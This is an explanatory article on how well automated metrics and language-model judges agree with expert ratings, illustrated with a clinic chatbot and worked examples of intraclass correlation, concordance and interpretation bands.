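# Agreement between automated metrics and human expert ratings

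## What it would mean for a metric to replace an expert

An automated metric scores an AI system's output without a person judging it. Expert ratings are scores from people with professional knowledge of the subject. Because experts are slow and expensive, developers often use automated metrics instead. Whether this substitution is sound depends on how well the two sets of scores agree. Agreement can mean several things, and statisticians measure each differently.

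Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers patients' questions about their prescriptions. A pharmacist has written a model answer to each test question, and a program scores the chatbot by the share of the model answer's words that appear in its reply. A physician marks the same replies from 0 to 10. The clinic wants to know when it could use the program's score instead of the physician's. If the model answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine," the reply "Do take ibuprofen with this medicine" contains six of its seven words and could hurt someone. The reply "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on these tablets" is correct but contains only one of the seven. A score that fails on this question might still separate a good chatbot from a bad one over a thousand replies.

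### The families of metric

Keyword coverage is the simplest family of metrics. An expert lists the terms a good answer should contain (for chest pain, perhaps "ambulance", "arm" and "breathless"), and a program counts how many appear.

Overlap metrics compare the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) with those in a text that a person wrote beforehand. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the human text, usually for runs of one to four words, and penalises output that is too short. *ROUGE* (2004) makes a similar comparison for summaries but gives more weight to how much of the human text the output covers. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) also counts matches between synonyms and between forms of a word, such as "computers" and "computer". It combines precision P (the share of the output's words that find a match)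 with recall R (the share of the human text's words that do) as 10PR/(R + 9P), which puts most of the weight on recall. It then lowers the score if the matches are scattered in short chunks. The dangerous ibuprofen reply has a P of 1, an R of 6/7 and matches in two chunks, so it scores about 0.85 out of 1, while the safe reply scores about 0.07.

Embedding similarity deals with part of this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses embeddings that also depend on the surrounding sentence. It pairs each word of the human text with the most similar word of the output and averages the similarities, then does the same from the output to the human text and combines the two averages. In the paper's example, the human text is "people like foreign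 cars". Counting shared words favours "people like visiting places abroad" over "consumers prefer imported cars", and matching by embedding is meant to reverse that order.

All of these metrics are lightweight, meaning that simple rules or small models compute them. Two other families work differently. In one, a program checks the output directly, for instance by looking up the dose from a chatbot's reply in the clinic's drug database, or by running generated code to see whether it works. If such a check covers everything that matters, nobody needs the expert's opinion. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these tasks with rating response quality, where there is no ground truth and human judgment defines the right label.

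The last family is the language-model judge, a large language model that developers prompt to score outputs, usually against a written rubric. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, each case has thirty yes/no criteria. The judge receives the clinical context, a reply and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false with a short reason. Other rubrics use graded scales. One judge in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) scores a medical answer 1 if it omits something of great clinical significance, 2 if the omission matters little, and 3 if nothing necessary is missing.

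BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore are reference-based metrics, which compare the output with a model answer called the reference. Reference-free metrics don't need one. This matters in practice because an expert has to write every reference, and new questions from patients won't have one. A judge can work with or without a reference. It can instead use thirty expert-written criteria for each case, but writing those also takes expert time.

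### Four questions about two sets of scores

The clinic now has two columns of numbers, the program's scores and the physician's. It can first measure association, or how closely the two columns rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever one score always rises with the other, even along a curve. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of replies that the two scorers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Coarse scales cause trouble for these two rank correlations because they produce many ties, as when a hundred replies are scored from 1 to 5. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Correlation* that researchers still dispute how well rank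 correlations handle ties.

Absolute agreement, unlike association, requires both scorers to give the same reply the same number. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) illustrates the difference with the calipers that doctors use to measure fat under the skin. Calipers close on a fold of skin, so they measure two thicknesses of fat. The full readings correlate perfectly with the same readings halved, but nobody could mix the two in one set of records. Similarly, raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a baseline b and divide by 1 − b to make them easier to read. This changes the scores but not their correlation with human ratings. Consistency lies between association and absolute agreement. It is how closely two raters' scores match after ignoring a constant difference, such as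 when one examiner always marks two points low.

The simplest statistic for absolute agreement is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between two scores, in the units of the scale. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, uses it to compare automated graders with physicians. Weighted kappa, which suits ordered categories such as "unsafe", "adequate" and "good", measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing data. It also treats raters as interchangeable, and Elangovan and colleagues think this is plainly false of people and machines. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a ratio of variances, has one version for absolute agreement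 and another for consistency.

Reliability is the repeatability of scores, or formally the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the items and not from raters or noise. A physician who marks the same reply 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday has a reliability problem, and so does an LLM judge whose verdict changes from run to run. A word-overlap program returns the same score every time, but that is of little use by itself, because a perfectly repeatable program or judge can make the same mistake on every run. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that rerunning one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's sampling. A developer has to vary the wording of the instructions to learn whether it affects the verdicts, and needs trusted labels to learn whether the verdicts are right.

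The expert's reliability also matters. Bland and Altman observe that even a perfect new method of measurement will fail to agree with a noisy old one.

That leaves validity, whether the scores measure the intended quality. The clinic has to specify that quality, which researchers call the construct, before anyone can test for it, because a score from 0 to 10 could reflect accuracy, completeness, tone or some unstated mix of them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns validity into two tests. The verdict should stay the same when an edit such as reformatting leaves the construct unchanged, and it should move when a small edit alters the construct. The paper proves that doing well on either test doesn't limit how badly a judge can do on the other. Its example is a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is unaffected by irrelevant influences but also doesn't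 respond to temperature. The clinic's program does badly on both tests with a single sentence. Deleting "not" barely changes its score, and a harmless rewording makes the score collapse.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take a broader view from the social sciences, where validity rests on several kinds of evidence. Comparing a metric with expert ratings tests convergent validity, which is agreement with measurements that are already trusted. Discriminant validity requires that scores differ from measurements of other things, so the clinic should worry if its metric tracks the politeness of a reply. Wallach and colleagues also insist that validity in one use does not establish validity in another, so a metric that works for prescription questions needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to questions about depression.

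Five replies are enough to show how the four properties differ. The numbers in this table are invented. "Length" gives one point for every thirty words, "fixed score" gives every reply a 6, and the last two columns represent two runs of the same language-model judge.

| Reply | Physician | Length | Fixed score | Judge, run 1 | Judge, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
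| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Pearson correlation with physician | | 1.00 | undefined | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Length scores correlate perfectly with the physician's ratings but have the largest error. The clinic could eliminate the error by adding three points to every length score, which would make the two columns identical. But if the chatbot pads reply 1 with 120 words about parking, its length score rises from 1 to 5 while its medical content gets no better. Length correlated with the physician's ratings only because the better replies happened to be longer, so it was never a valid measure of quality.

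The fixed score has the smallest error in the table, but it gives the best and worst replies the same score. It also repeats perfectly, although its reliability is strictly undefined because its scores have no variance. The judge's two runs differ by four points on four of the five replies, yet their average equals the physician's mark on all five. Real errors do not cancel this exactly. More runs would help this judge but not the length score.

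### What the clinic will do with the score

Which of these failures matters depends on the use. If the clinic wants a mark for each reply, perhaps to show a patient how far to trust it, it needs item-level evidence, which compares scores of single outputs. If anyone will read the mark as a number, absolute agreement matters as well as association.

Choosing between two chatbots tolerates more metric error, because the clinic compares averages over many replies (the system level) and much of the random error cancels out. A metric that scores every system three points too low doesn't change the ranking, but an error that favours one system can, as when a length score favours the wordier chatbot. BLEU was designed for system-level comparison. Banerjee and Lavie explain that BLEU takes a geometric average of its n-gram scores, so a sentence with no matching run of four words gets zero however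 good it is, and they warn that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless. Success at the system level therefore doesn't justify using a metric to score single replies. It can also rest on very few data points, because a clinic that compares four chatbots has only four averages to correlate, however many replies went into each.

A third use is to flag replies for a physician to review. The metric then only has to put each reply on the right side of a cut-off, not give it the right score or rank all the replies, so the useful statistics are the two error rates at that cut-off. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are dangerous and the metric flags 100, of which 15 are dangerous. It misses 5 of the 20 dangerous replies, a false-accept rate of 25%, and flags 85 of the 980 safe ones, a false-reject rate of about 9%. Its overall accuracy is 91%, while a metric that flagged nothing would reach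 98% and miss every dangerous reply. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates against trusted labels, and the example shows why accuracy alone is not enough when one kind of mistake is rare and serious.

### How close is close enough

Bland and Altman's rule for replacing one instrument with another is to estimate how far the new method is likely to differ from the old, and to make the replacement if a difference of that size would not change what anyone does. For meters that measure how fast a patient can breathe out, they suggest that a difference of 10 litres a minute would be harmless and one of 100 would not. The tolerable difference is a matter of judgment, and they advise setting it before collecting the data. The clinic could likewise decide in advance that a difference of one point on the physician's scale is tolerable and three points is not.

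If a metric differs from a physician's rating by three points, a second physician might differ by as much. It would be odd to reject a metric for disagreeing with an expert no more than the expert's colleagues do. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) object that no accepted value of kappa or correlation settles whether a model may replace a person, and they propose a direct comparison. At least three people label the same items. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model's label or that person's is closer to the labels of the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. They consider the replacement justified if the model, with that allowance, has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of the people.

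Omar and colleagues relax the requirement that the same people label every item. Their test draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. They advise using the test only where the humans' own alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the humans may have no shared judgment for the model to preserve.

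Both tests compare the model with the people on the panel. If the clinic recruits crowd workers, a pass justifies replacing a crowd worker. To justify replacing its physician, the clinic needs several physicians to label the same replies. It was hoping to avoid paying for physician labels, but it would need them only for a sample.

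## How the intraclass correlation is calculated

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Its versions differ in which other sources of variance they include in the total, and their values range from 0.17 to 0.91 on one widely used set of ratings.

### A model of a single score

Suppose k raters each score the same n items. The model behind the ICC splits every score into four parts:

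score = grand mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The grand mean is the average over all items and raters. The item effect is the difference between an item's true score (its average over many repeated ratings) and the grand mean. The rater effect is how lenient or harsh a rater is overall. The residual is what remains, which combines a rater's particular reaction to one item (the interaction) with random error. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, point out that these two are inseparable if each rater scores each item only once. A word-overlap program has no random error, so its residuals are all interaction.

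The model treats the item effects, rater effects and residuals as independent random draws, each with its own variance. Two raters' scores for the same item then have only the item effect in common, so the covariance of the two scores equals the item variance. The variance of either score is the sum of all three variances. Dividing covariance by variance gives a correlation:

ICC(A,1) = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

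The A stands for absolute agreement and the 1 for the score of a single rater. Shrout and Fleiss take this as the definition of an ICC, the correlation between one rating of an item and another rating of the same item. If differences in leniency don't matter, the rater variance drops out and leaves the consistency form:

ICC(C,1) = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

### From scores to variances

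Shrout and Fleiss illustrate the calculation with four human judges who each rate six subjects. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the ratings with their averages.

| Subject | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
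| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

Judge 2 gave Subject 1 a score of 2. The grand mean is 5.29. Subject 1's mean score is 0.71 above it and Judge 2's is 2.79 below it, so the two effects together give a predicted score of 5.29 + 0.71 − 2.79 = 3.21. The residual is 2 − 3.21 = −1.21.

The three variances have to come from averages like these, and analysis of variance does this with four quantities called mean squares:

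- B, between items, is k times the variance of the item averages.
- J, between judges, is n times the variance of the judges' averages.
- E, the residual mean square, is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (n − 1)(k − 1).
- W, within items, is the variance of the scores for one item, averaged over the items.

Dividing B by k and J by n would overstate the item and rater variances, because B and J also contain noise. An item's average over k raters still carries 1/k of the residual variance, so B comes to about k times the item variance plus the residual variance. Similarly, J comes to about n times the rater variance plus the residual variance, while E estimates the residual variance alone. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive these relations, which they say medical and psychological articles seldom quote. Solving them gives:

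item variance ≈ (B − E)/k

rater variance ≈ (J − E)/n

residual variance ≈ E

In the example, B is 11.24, J is 32.49 and E is 1.02. The item variance is about 2.56, the rater variance 5.24 and the residual variance 1.02. Differences in the judges' severity contribute about twice as much variance as differences between the subjects. ICC(A,1) is 2.56 divided by the total of 8.82, or 0.29. Leaving out the rater variance reduces the total to 3.58 and raises the coefficient to 0.71, which is ICC(C,1). The judges order the subjects in roughly the same way, but Judge 1 gives marks about five points higher than Judge 2.

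Substituting the mean squares into the ratios gives the usual formulas. The table also matches Shrout and Fleiss's naming system to the later one in McGraw and Wong's *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (1996).

| McGraw and Wong | Shrout and Fleiss | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1) | ICC(1,1) | (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) | 0.17 |
| ICC(A,1) | ICC(2,1) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E + k(J − E)/n) | 0.29 |
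| ICC(C,1) | ICC(3,1) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E) | 0.71 |
| ICC(k) | ICC(1,k) | (B − W) / B | 0.44 |
| ICC(A,k) | ICC(2,k) | (B − E) / (B + (J − E)/n) | 0.62 |
| ICC(C,k) | ICC(3,k) | (B − E) / B | 0.91 |

Six subjects are too few to estimate any of these precisely. The Stata manual's entry for *icc* uses the same data and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.76 for ICC(A,1).

### Whether every rater scores every item

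ICC(1) applies to a one-way design, in which each item has its own set of raters. A reply that happens to be rated by harsh physicians gets a low average, so differences in rater severity increase B. The one-way formula removes this increase by subtracting W, which contains both rater and residual variance.

Shrout and Fleiss's four judges rated every subject, which makes the design two-way. Each subject faced the same mixture of harsh and lenient judges, so differences in severity don't contribute to B. Subtracting W (6.26 here) therefore removes rater variance that B doesn't contain, and the estimate of the item variance falls from 2.56 to 1.24. As a result, ICC(1) is 0.17, below even the agreement coefficient. Liljequist and colleagues show that when raters differ in severity, ICC(1) from a two-way design estimates neither the agreement nor the consistency coefficient, and they advise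 against using it. The design is also two-way when a program and a physician score the same replies, so a study comparing them shouldn't report ICC(1) unless their average scores are about equal.

Many annotation projects fall between the two designs. Three physicians might share 300 replies so that each reply gets two of them, with the three possible pairs taking a hundred replies each. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, extend the ICC to such incomplete designs. For the consistency of average ratings, they count as error

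q × rater variance + residual variance / k

where k is now the harmonic mean of the number of raters per item. The factor q measures how little the raters overlap. It is 0 when the same raters score everything and 1/k when no two items share a rater. For the three physicians q is about 1/6, so a sixth of the rater variance counts as error even though the clinic wants only consistency. When no two items share a rater, the consistency coefficient becomes identical to the agreement coefficient.

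### Agreement or consistency, random or fixed raters

Ten Hove and colleagues base the choice between agreement and consistency on how the scores will be used. Comparing a score with a fixed threshold, as in a diagnostic test or a school exam, requires agreement. Ranking and correlation require only consistency, as long as the same raters score everything.

Bartko argued in 1976 that the consistency form is never an appropriate measure of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss gave a counterexample in which one judge rates every subject and a researcher correlates the ratings with another variable. The judge's harshness shifts all the ratings equally and can't affect the correlation, so counting it as error would make the ratings look less reliable than they are for that purpose. The counterexample works, but it depends on one judge doing all the rating. If several judges divide the subjects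 among them and the researcher pools the results, differences in the judges' harshness become error.

The analyst also chooses whether to treat the raters as random (a sample from a larger population) or fixed (the only raters of interest). Shrout and Fleiss paired agreement with random raters and consistency with fixed ones. McGraw and Wong separated the two choices and arrived at ten forms of the ICC, which can be calculated with the six formulas in the table. In the example, ICC(A,1) is 0.29 whether the raters are random or fixed, but the choice determines the population of raters to which that value applies.

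The fixed-rater model requires each item's interactions to add up to zero across the raters. This makes the interactions negatively correlated, so the true ICC can be negative. ICC(3,k) can be estimated only by assuming that there is no interaction. Liljequist and colleagues find the zero-sum restriction artificial and show that dropping it leads to the same formulas. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that raters are seldom if ever fixed, since even US Supreme Court judges belong to a wider pool of candidates.

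A comparison between a metric and an expert fits neither the fixed-rater nor the random-rater model well. The program is a fixed rater because the clinic intends to use only that program. The physician represents other physicians, but data from one physician contain no information about how much physicians vary, even if the software is set to treat the raters as random.

### Single ratings and averages

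Averaging the scores of m raters divides the rater variance and the residual variance by m and leaves the item variance alone. This is why the last three coefficients in the table are higher than their single-rater counterparts. If c is a single-rater coefficient, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the coefficient for the average of m raters:

C = mc / (1 + (m − 1)c)

With c = 0.29 and m = 4 this gives 0.62, as in the table. In the other direction, c = C / (m − (m − 1)C). The number of raters needed to reach a target C is

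m = C(1 − c) / (c(1 − C))

Reaching 0.9 in the example would take about 22 judges for absolute agreement but only four for consistency, because averaging a few judges removes most of the residual variance while their differences in severity remain large. Shrout and Fleiss recommend planning with the lower end of the confidence interval for c rather than the estimate, which guards against recruiting too few raters because a pilot study happened to give a high estimate.

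They also describe how the average form can mislead. A 1972 study of interpersonal warmth had 30 observers rate 15 people and reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean of the 30 ratings. The researcher drew conclusions about how single observers perceive warmth, but solving the formula for a single observer gives a reliability of only about 0.23. Both numbers are correct, but conclusions about single observers should rest on the single-observer figure. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise researchers to match the coefficient to the way they will use the scores. For example, a clinic that will rely on one physician's mark needs the single-rater form even if three physicians took part in the reliability study.

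### A metric as the second rater

With two raters, a physician and a metric, the formulas reduce to quantities that any spreadsheet can produce. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of the two columns of scores, cov their covariance, and d the difference between their means. Then:

ICC(C,1) = 2cov / (V₁ + V₂)

ICC(A,1) = 2cov / (V₁ + V₂ + d² − D/n)

Here D is the variance of the item-by-item differences between the two columns. As the number of items grows, the term D/n shrinks, leaving the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). On a plot of metric scores against expert scores, the coefficient reflects how closely the points follow the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two scores are equal. Germans Trias' *Agreement assessment* (2025), a set of slides from a Catalan research institute, lists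 equal means, equal variances and a correlation of 1 as the conditions for a perfect value. According to the slides, Carrasco and Jover (2003) proved the general equivalence between Lin's coefficient and the ICC.

A metric can meet the condition on correlation and still fail one of the others. Suppose the physician scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the scale from 0 to 10, and three invented metrics each produce scores that lie on a straight line when plotted against the physician's.

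| Metric | Its scores | Pearson r | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert + 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert + 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 + 0.1 × (expert − 3) | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The physician's marks have a variance of 2.5. Adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged, so for the metric that scores one point high, both variances and the covariance are 2.5. D is zero because the difference is the same for every reply. ICC(A,1) is therefore 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. Because the formula squares the difference, a shift of two points adds 4 to the denominator instead of 1. The coefficient then falls to 5/9, or 0.56. Neither shift changes the consistency form.

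The third metric has the same mean as the physician and ranks the replies perfectly, but its scores span only 0.4 points, while the physician's span four. The covariance is 0.25 and the metric's variance is only 0.025, so ICC(C,1) is 0.5/2.525, or 0.20. The value is low despite the perfect ranking because a change of scale affects the consistency form, although an added constant does not. The metric scores the weak replies too high and the strong ones too low, and the model counts this pattern as interaction. If the clinic only wants to rank replies, 0.20 badly understates the metric's usefulness, and Spearman's correlation, which is 1 here, would describe it better.

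Agreement (0.24) is also oddly higher than consistency (0.20), even though agreement is the stricter standard. This happens because the term D/n, which is 0.405 with five replies, cuts the denominator from 2.525 to 2.12. In terms of the mean squares, J is zero and E is about 1, so the estimate of the rater variance is negative. With several hundred replies and the same spread of scores, both coefficients would be about 0.20. The Stata manual has a milder case, with IQ scores for ten mothers and their adopted-away children. When the two groups' averages differ by 3 points, ICC(A,1) is 0.720 and ICC(C,1) is 0.714. When they differ by 15 points, ICC(A,1) drops to 0.485 and ICC(C,1) stays at 0.714.

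The manual of the statistics package Genstat writes Lin's coefficient in a form that separates these faults:

concordance = r × 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The compressed metric has v = 10 and u = 0, which gives 2/10.1, or 0.20. Leaving out u² turns the expression into ICC(C,1). Readers can therefore locate the problem if a study reports Pearson's r and both ICCs. If ICC(C,1) is well below r, the metric's scores vary too little or too much, and if ICC(A,1) is well below ICC(C,1), they are too high or too low on average. Because the fraction can't exceed 1, stretching and shifting a metric's scores can't raise its ICC above r, apart from small-sample effects.

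Liljequist and colleagues recommend a similar approach for reliability studies in general. They suggest calculating all three single-rater coefficients, treating a consistency value above the agreement value as a sign of bias, and confirming the bias with an F-test on J/E. That ratio is about 32 for Shrout and Fleiss's judges. It is zero for the compressed metric, so their check would miss the fault, and Pearson's r is needed to detect it.

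The compressed metric also violates the model's assumption that all raters' scores have the same spread. Chen and Barnhart (2008), in *Comparison of ICC and CCC for assessing agreement*, warn that the usual ICC estimates converge on the right value only if the assumptions of the analysis of variance hold, and that in practice these assumptions often don't hold. Lin's coefficient uses only means, variances and a covariance, so it can describe two columns of scores without that model. Software versions of Lin's coefficient differ slightly. His original formula divides the variances by n, while the calculations above divide by n − 1. For the metric that scores one point high, the original formula would give 0.80 instead of 0.83.

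Real instruments tend to combine several of these faults. The Germans Trias slides compare two ways of measuring body fat in 90 adolescent girls, skinfold calipers and an X-ray scan, at three ages. Real differences between girls and over time contribute a variance of 9.51. The constant gap between the methods adds 5.16, disagreements specific to particular girls add 2.11, and random error adds 0.77. The total variance is 17.55, so agreement is 9.51/17.55, or 0.54. Without the constant gap it would be 0.77, so correcting the calipers' average reading would recover much, but not all, of the lost agreement.

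The slides also warn against averaging repeated measurements before calculating agreement, because this hides random error, unless users of the method will average them too. The same applies to a language-model judge. If the clinic validates the mean of five runs but then runs the judge once per reply, the coefficient overstates the reliability of the single-run scores.

Average-rater coefficients also need care when one rater is a metric. For the metric that scores two points high, ICC(A,1) is 0.56, but ICC(A,2) is 0.71. The higher figure applies to the average of the metric's score and the physician's, which the clinic could calculate only if the physician kept rating.

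## How to interpret a high or low intraclass correlation

Researchers usually translate an ICC into a word such as "good". Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They note that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and they suggest their bands for studies with at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. A comparison of one metric with one physician has too few raters to meet these conditions.

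### The same number under different labels

Other researchers divide the scale differently. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* (Kuriakose, Khan and colleagues, 2025), in which four reviewers scored twelve sets of treatment guidelines, labels ICCs below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything above that excellent. *Utilization of large language models in decision-making for sustainability in radiology* (Palm, Leutz-Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) counts 0.41 to 0.6 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.8 as good and 0.81 upwards as excellent. In that study, three senior radiologists rated four chatbots' answers to 30 questions about reducing the environmental impact of radiology, marking each answer from 1 to 4 for quality, understandability and ease of implementation. The overall ICC was 0.702, which is "good" by the study's own bands and "moderate" by Koo and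 Li's.

| Ratings of | ICC | Koo and Li | Palm and colleagues | Kuriakose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 0.765 | good | good | excellent |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.709 | moderate | good | good |
| All four chatbots | 0.702 | moderate | good | good |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.626 | moderate | good | good |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.599 | moderate | moderate | fair or good |

Llama's value falls in the gap between 0.59, where "fair" ends in the last column, and 0.60, where "good" begins.

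The form of the ICC can matter more than the choice of bands, and Palm and colleagues don't report which form they used. If 0.702 is the ICC for the average of the three radiologists' ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an ICC of 0.44 for a single radiologist, which is poor by Koo and Li's bands. If 0.702 is the ICC for a single radiologist, the ICC for the average of three would be 0.88.

Palm and colleagues also give no confidence interval, although Koo and Li say readers should base the reliability label on the interval rather than the estimate. In Koo and Li's invented example, an ICC of 0.932 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they describe the reliability as "good" to "excellent". Under the same rule, the label is almost useless for Shrout and Fleiss's six subjects, because the interval for absolute agreement ran from 0.02 to 0.76, which spans poor to good.

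A reader can skip the labels and convert the ICC into a size of error. Liljequist and colleagues rewrite the coefficient, for raters without a constant offset, as

ICC = 1 / (1 + (error SD / true SD)²)

where the true SD is the standard deviation of the items' true scores and the error SD is that of the errors in single ratings. An ICC of 0.8 means that the error is half as large as the spread of true scores. If the error has to be below a tenth of that spread, the ICC must be about 0.99.

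If the true quality of the clinic's replies has a standard deviation of two points on the scale from 0 to 10, an ICC of 0.9 means that each rating has a typical error of 0.67 points. Two raters' marks for the same reply will then differ by up to 1.8 points in 95% of cases. At an ICC of 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" band begins, that limit rises to 3.2 points, which is too much for the clinic because it had decided that it could tolerate a difference of one point but not three.

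### What makes the coefficient low

A metric can have a low intraclass correlation (ICC) with an expert's ratings because its scores are consistently too high or too low, because they vary too much or too little, or because they scatter around the expert's. The ICC can also be low when the metric's errors are small, if the items hardly differ from one another.

| Reply | Physician | Metric | Difference |
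|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

The consistency coefficient, ICC(C,1), is 0.91 and the agreement coefficient, ICC(A,1), is 0.71. The gap reflects a bias of two points. Subtracting two from every score raises ICC(A,1) to 0.92 and leaves ICC(C,1) unchanged. Liljequist and colleagues interpret the consistency coefficient as an estimate of the ICC after correcting the bias, an idea they trace to a 1947 proposal by Alexander. They advise reporting both values when the two differ in this way.

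The correction works only while the offset stays the same. The two-point gap is specific to this metric and this physician, so matching a more lenient physician would require a different correction. Liljequist and colleagues also warn that, with many items, their F-test for bias can be significant even when the bias is small, so the size of the offset deserves more attention than the p-value.

Rescaling can also help when a metric's scores are too compressed or too spread out. Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained a language model to write the closing summaries of eye-clinic letters. Four physicians and two language-model judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma2, then rated the summaries on a four-level scale. For medical correctness, 40% of the physicians' ratings were in the top or bottom category. GPT-3.5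 Turbo used those categories once in 85 ratings, and Gemma2 never did. Stretching the judges' scores would widen their range, but it could not separate summaries that a judge had rated the same. Gemma2 used only two categories for all 85 summaries, so its rescaled scores would still take only two values.

Matching the metric's mean and standard deviation to the physician's raises the ICC to its maximum, Pearson's r, but doesn't minimize the error. Suppose r is 0.6 and the physician's marks have a standard deviation of two points. Matching gives an ICC of 0.60 and a root-mean-square error of 1.8 points. Using linear regression to predict the physician's marks from the metric's scores reduces the error to 1.6 points, but it pulls the predictions towards the middle of the scale and lowers the ICC to 0.53. Regression is therefore the better choice for a clinic that wants accurate marks, despite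 the lower ICC. With either method, the clinic should fit the rescaling on one set of replies and check it on another, because a correction usually looks better on the data used to fit it.

Real scatter is harder to correct because linear rescaling doesn't change the strength of the correlation. Bland and Altman give the example of measuring how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a full-size flow meter and a mini version. The meters' average readings were almost identical, but the differences between the meters for individual people had a standard deviation of 38.8 litres a minute. Part of this is noise, which averaging reduces. Bland and Altman took two readings with each meter, and the variation between repeats would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 25. The rest is persistent disagreement about particular people, so averaging any number of readings would still leave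 a standard deviation of nearly 30. The scatter in a language-model judge's scores has the same two components, and repeated runs reduce only the noise.

The flow-meter data also show that the ICC falls when the items are more alike, even if the disagreement stays about the same. Applying the two-rater formulas to the 17 pairs of first readings gives an ICC(C,1) of 0.94. Ten of these people had readings between 400 and 500 on the full-size meter. Among those ten, the differences between the meters have a standard deviation of 37.3, about the same as for all 17, but ICC(C,1) falls to 0.64. The coefficient for the whole group is so high because Bland and Altman deliberately recruited colleagues and family members with a wide range of readings.

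In an extreme case from Palm and colleagues' data, the three radiologists gave Claude's answers 90 marks for understandability, and the reported averages imply that 89 were 4 and one was 3. The ICC for these marks is exactly zero in all its single-rater forms, because a single 3 makes the answers' average marks differ no more than noise would. Near-perfect agreement therefore produces the same coefficient as random marking. A narrow spread of marks may also explain why the four chatbots have different ICCs, which Palm and colleagues interpret as varying reliability. The radiologists' marks had standard deviations of 0.42 for ChatGPT and 0.44 for Gemini, which had the higher ICCs, and 0.37 for Llama and 0.22 for Claude. These figures mix differences between answers with disagreement between radiologists, so they cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

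In the thyroid study, the reviewers' ICC was lowest, at 0.689, when they rated how well the guidelines addressed putting their advice into practice. The twelve guidelines also differed least on this measure, because all of them scored badly.

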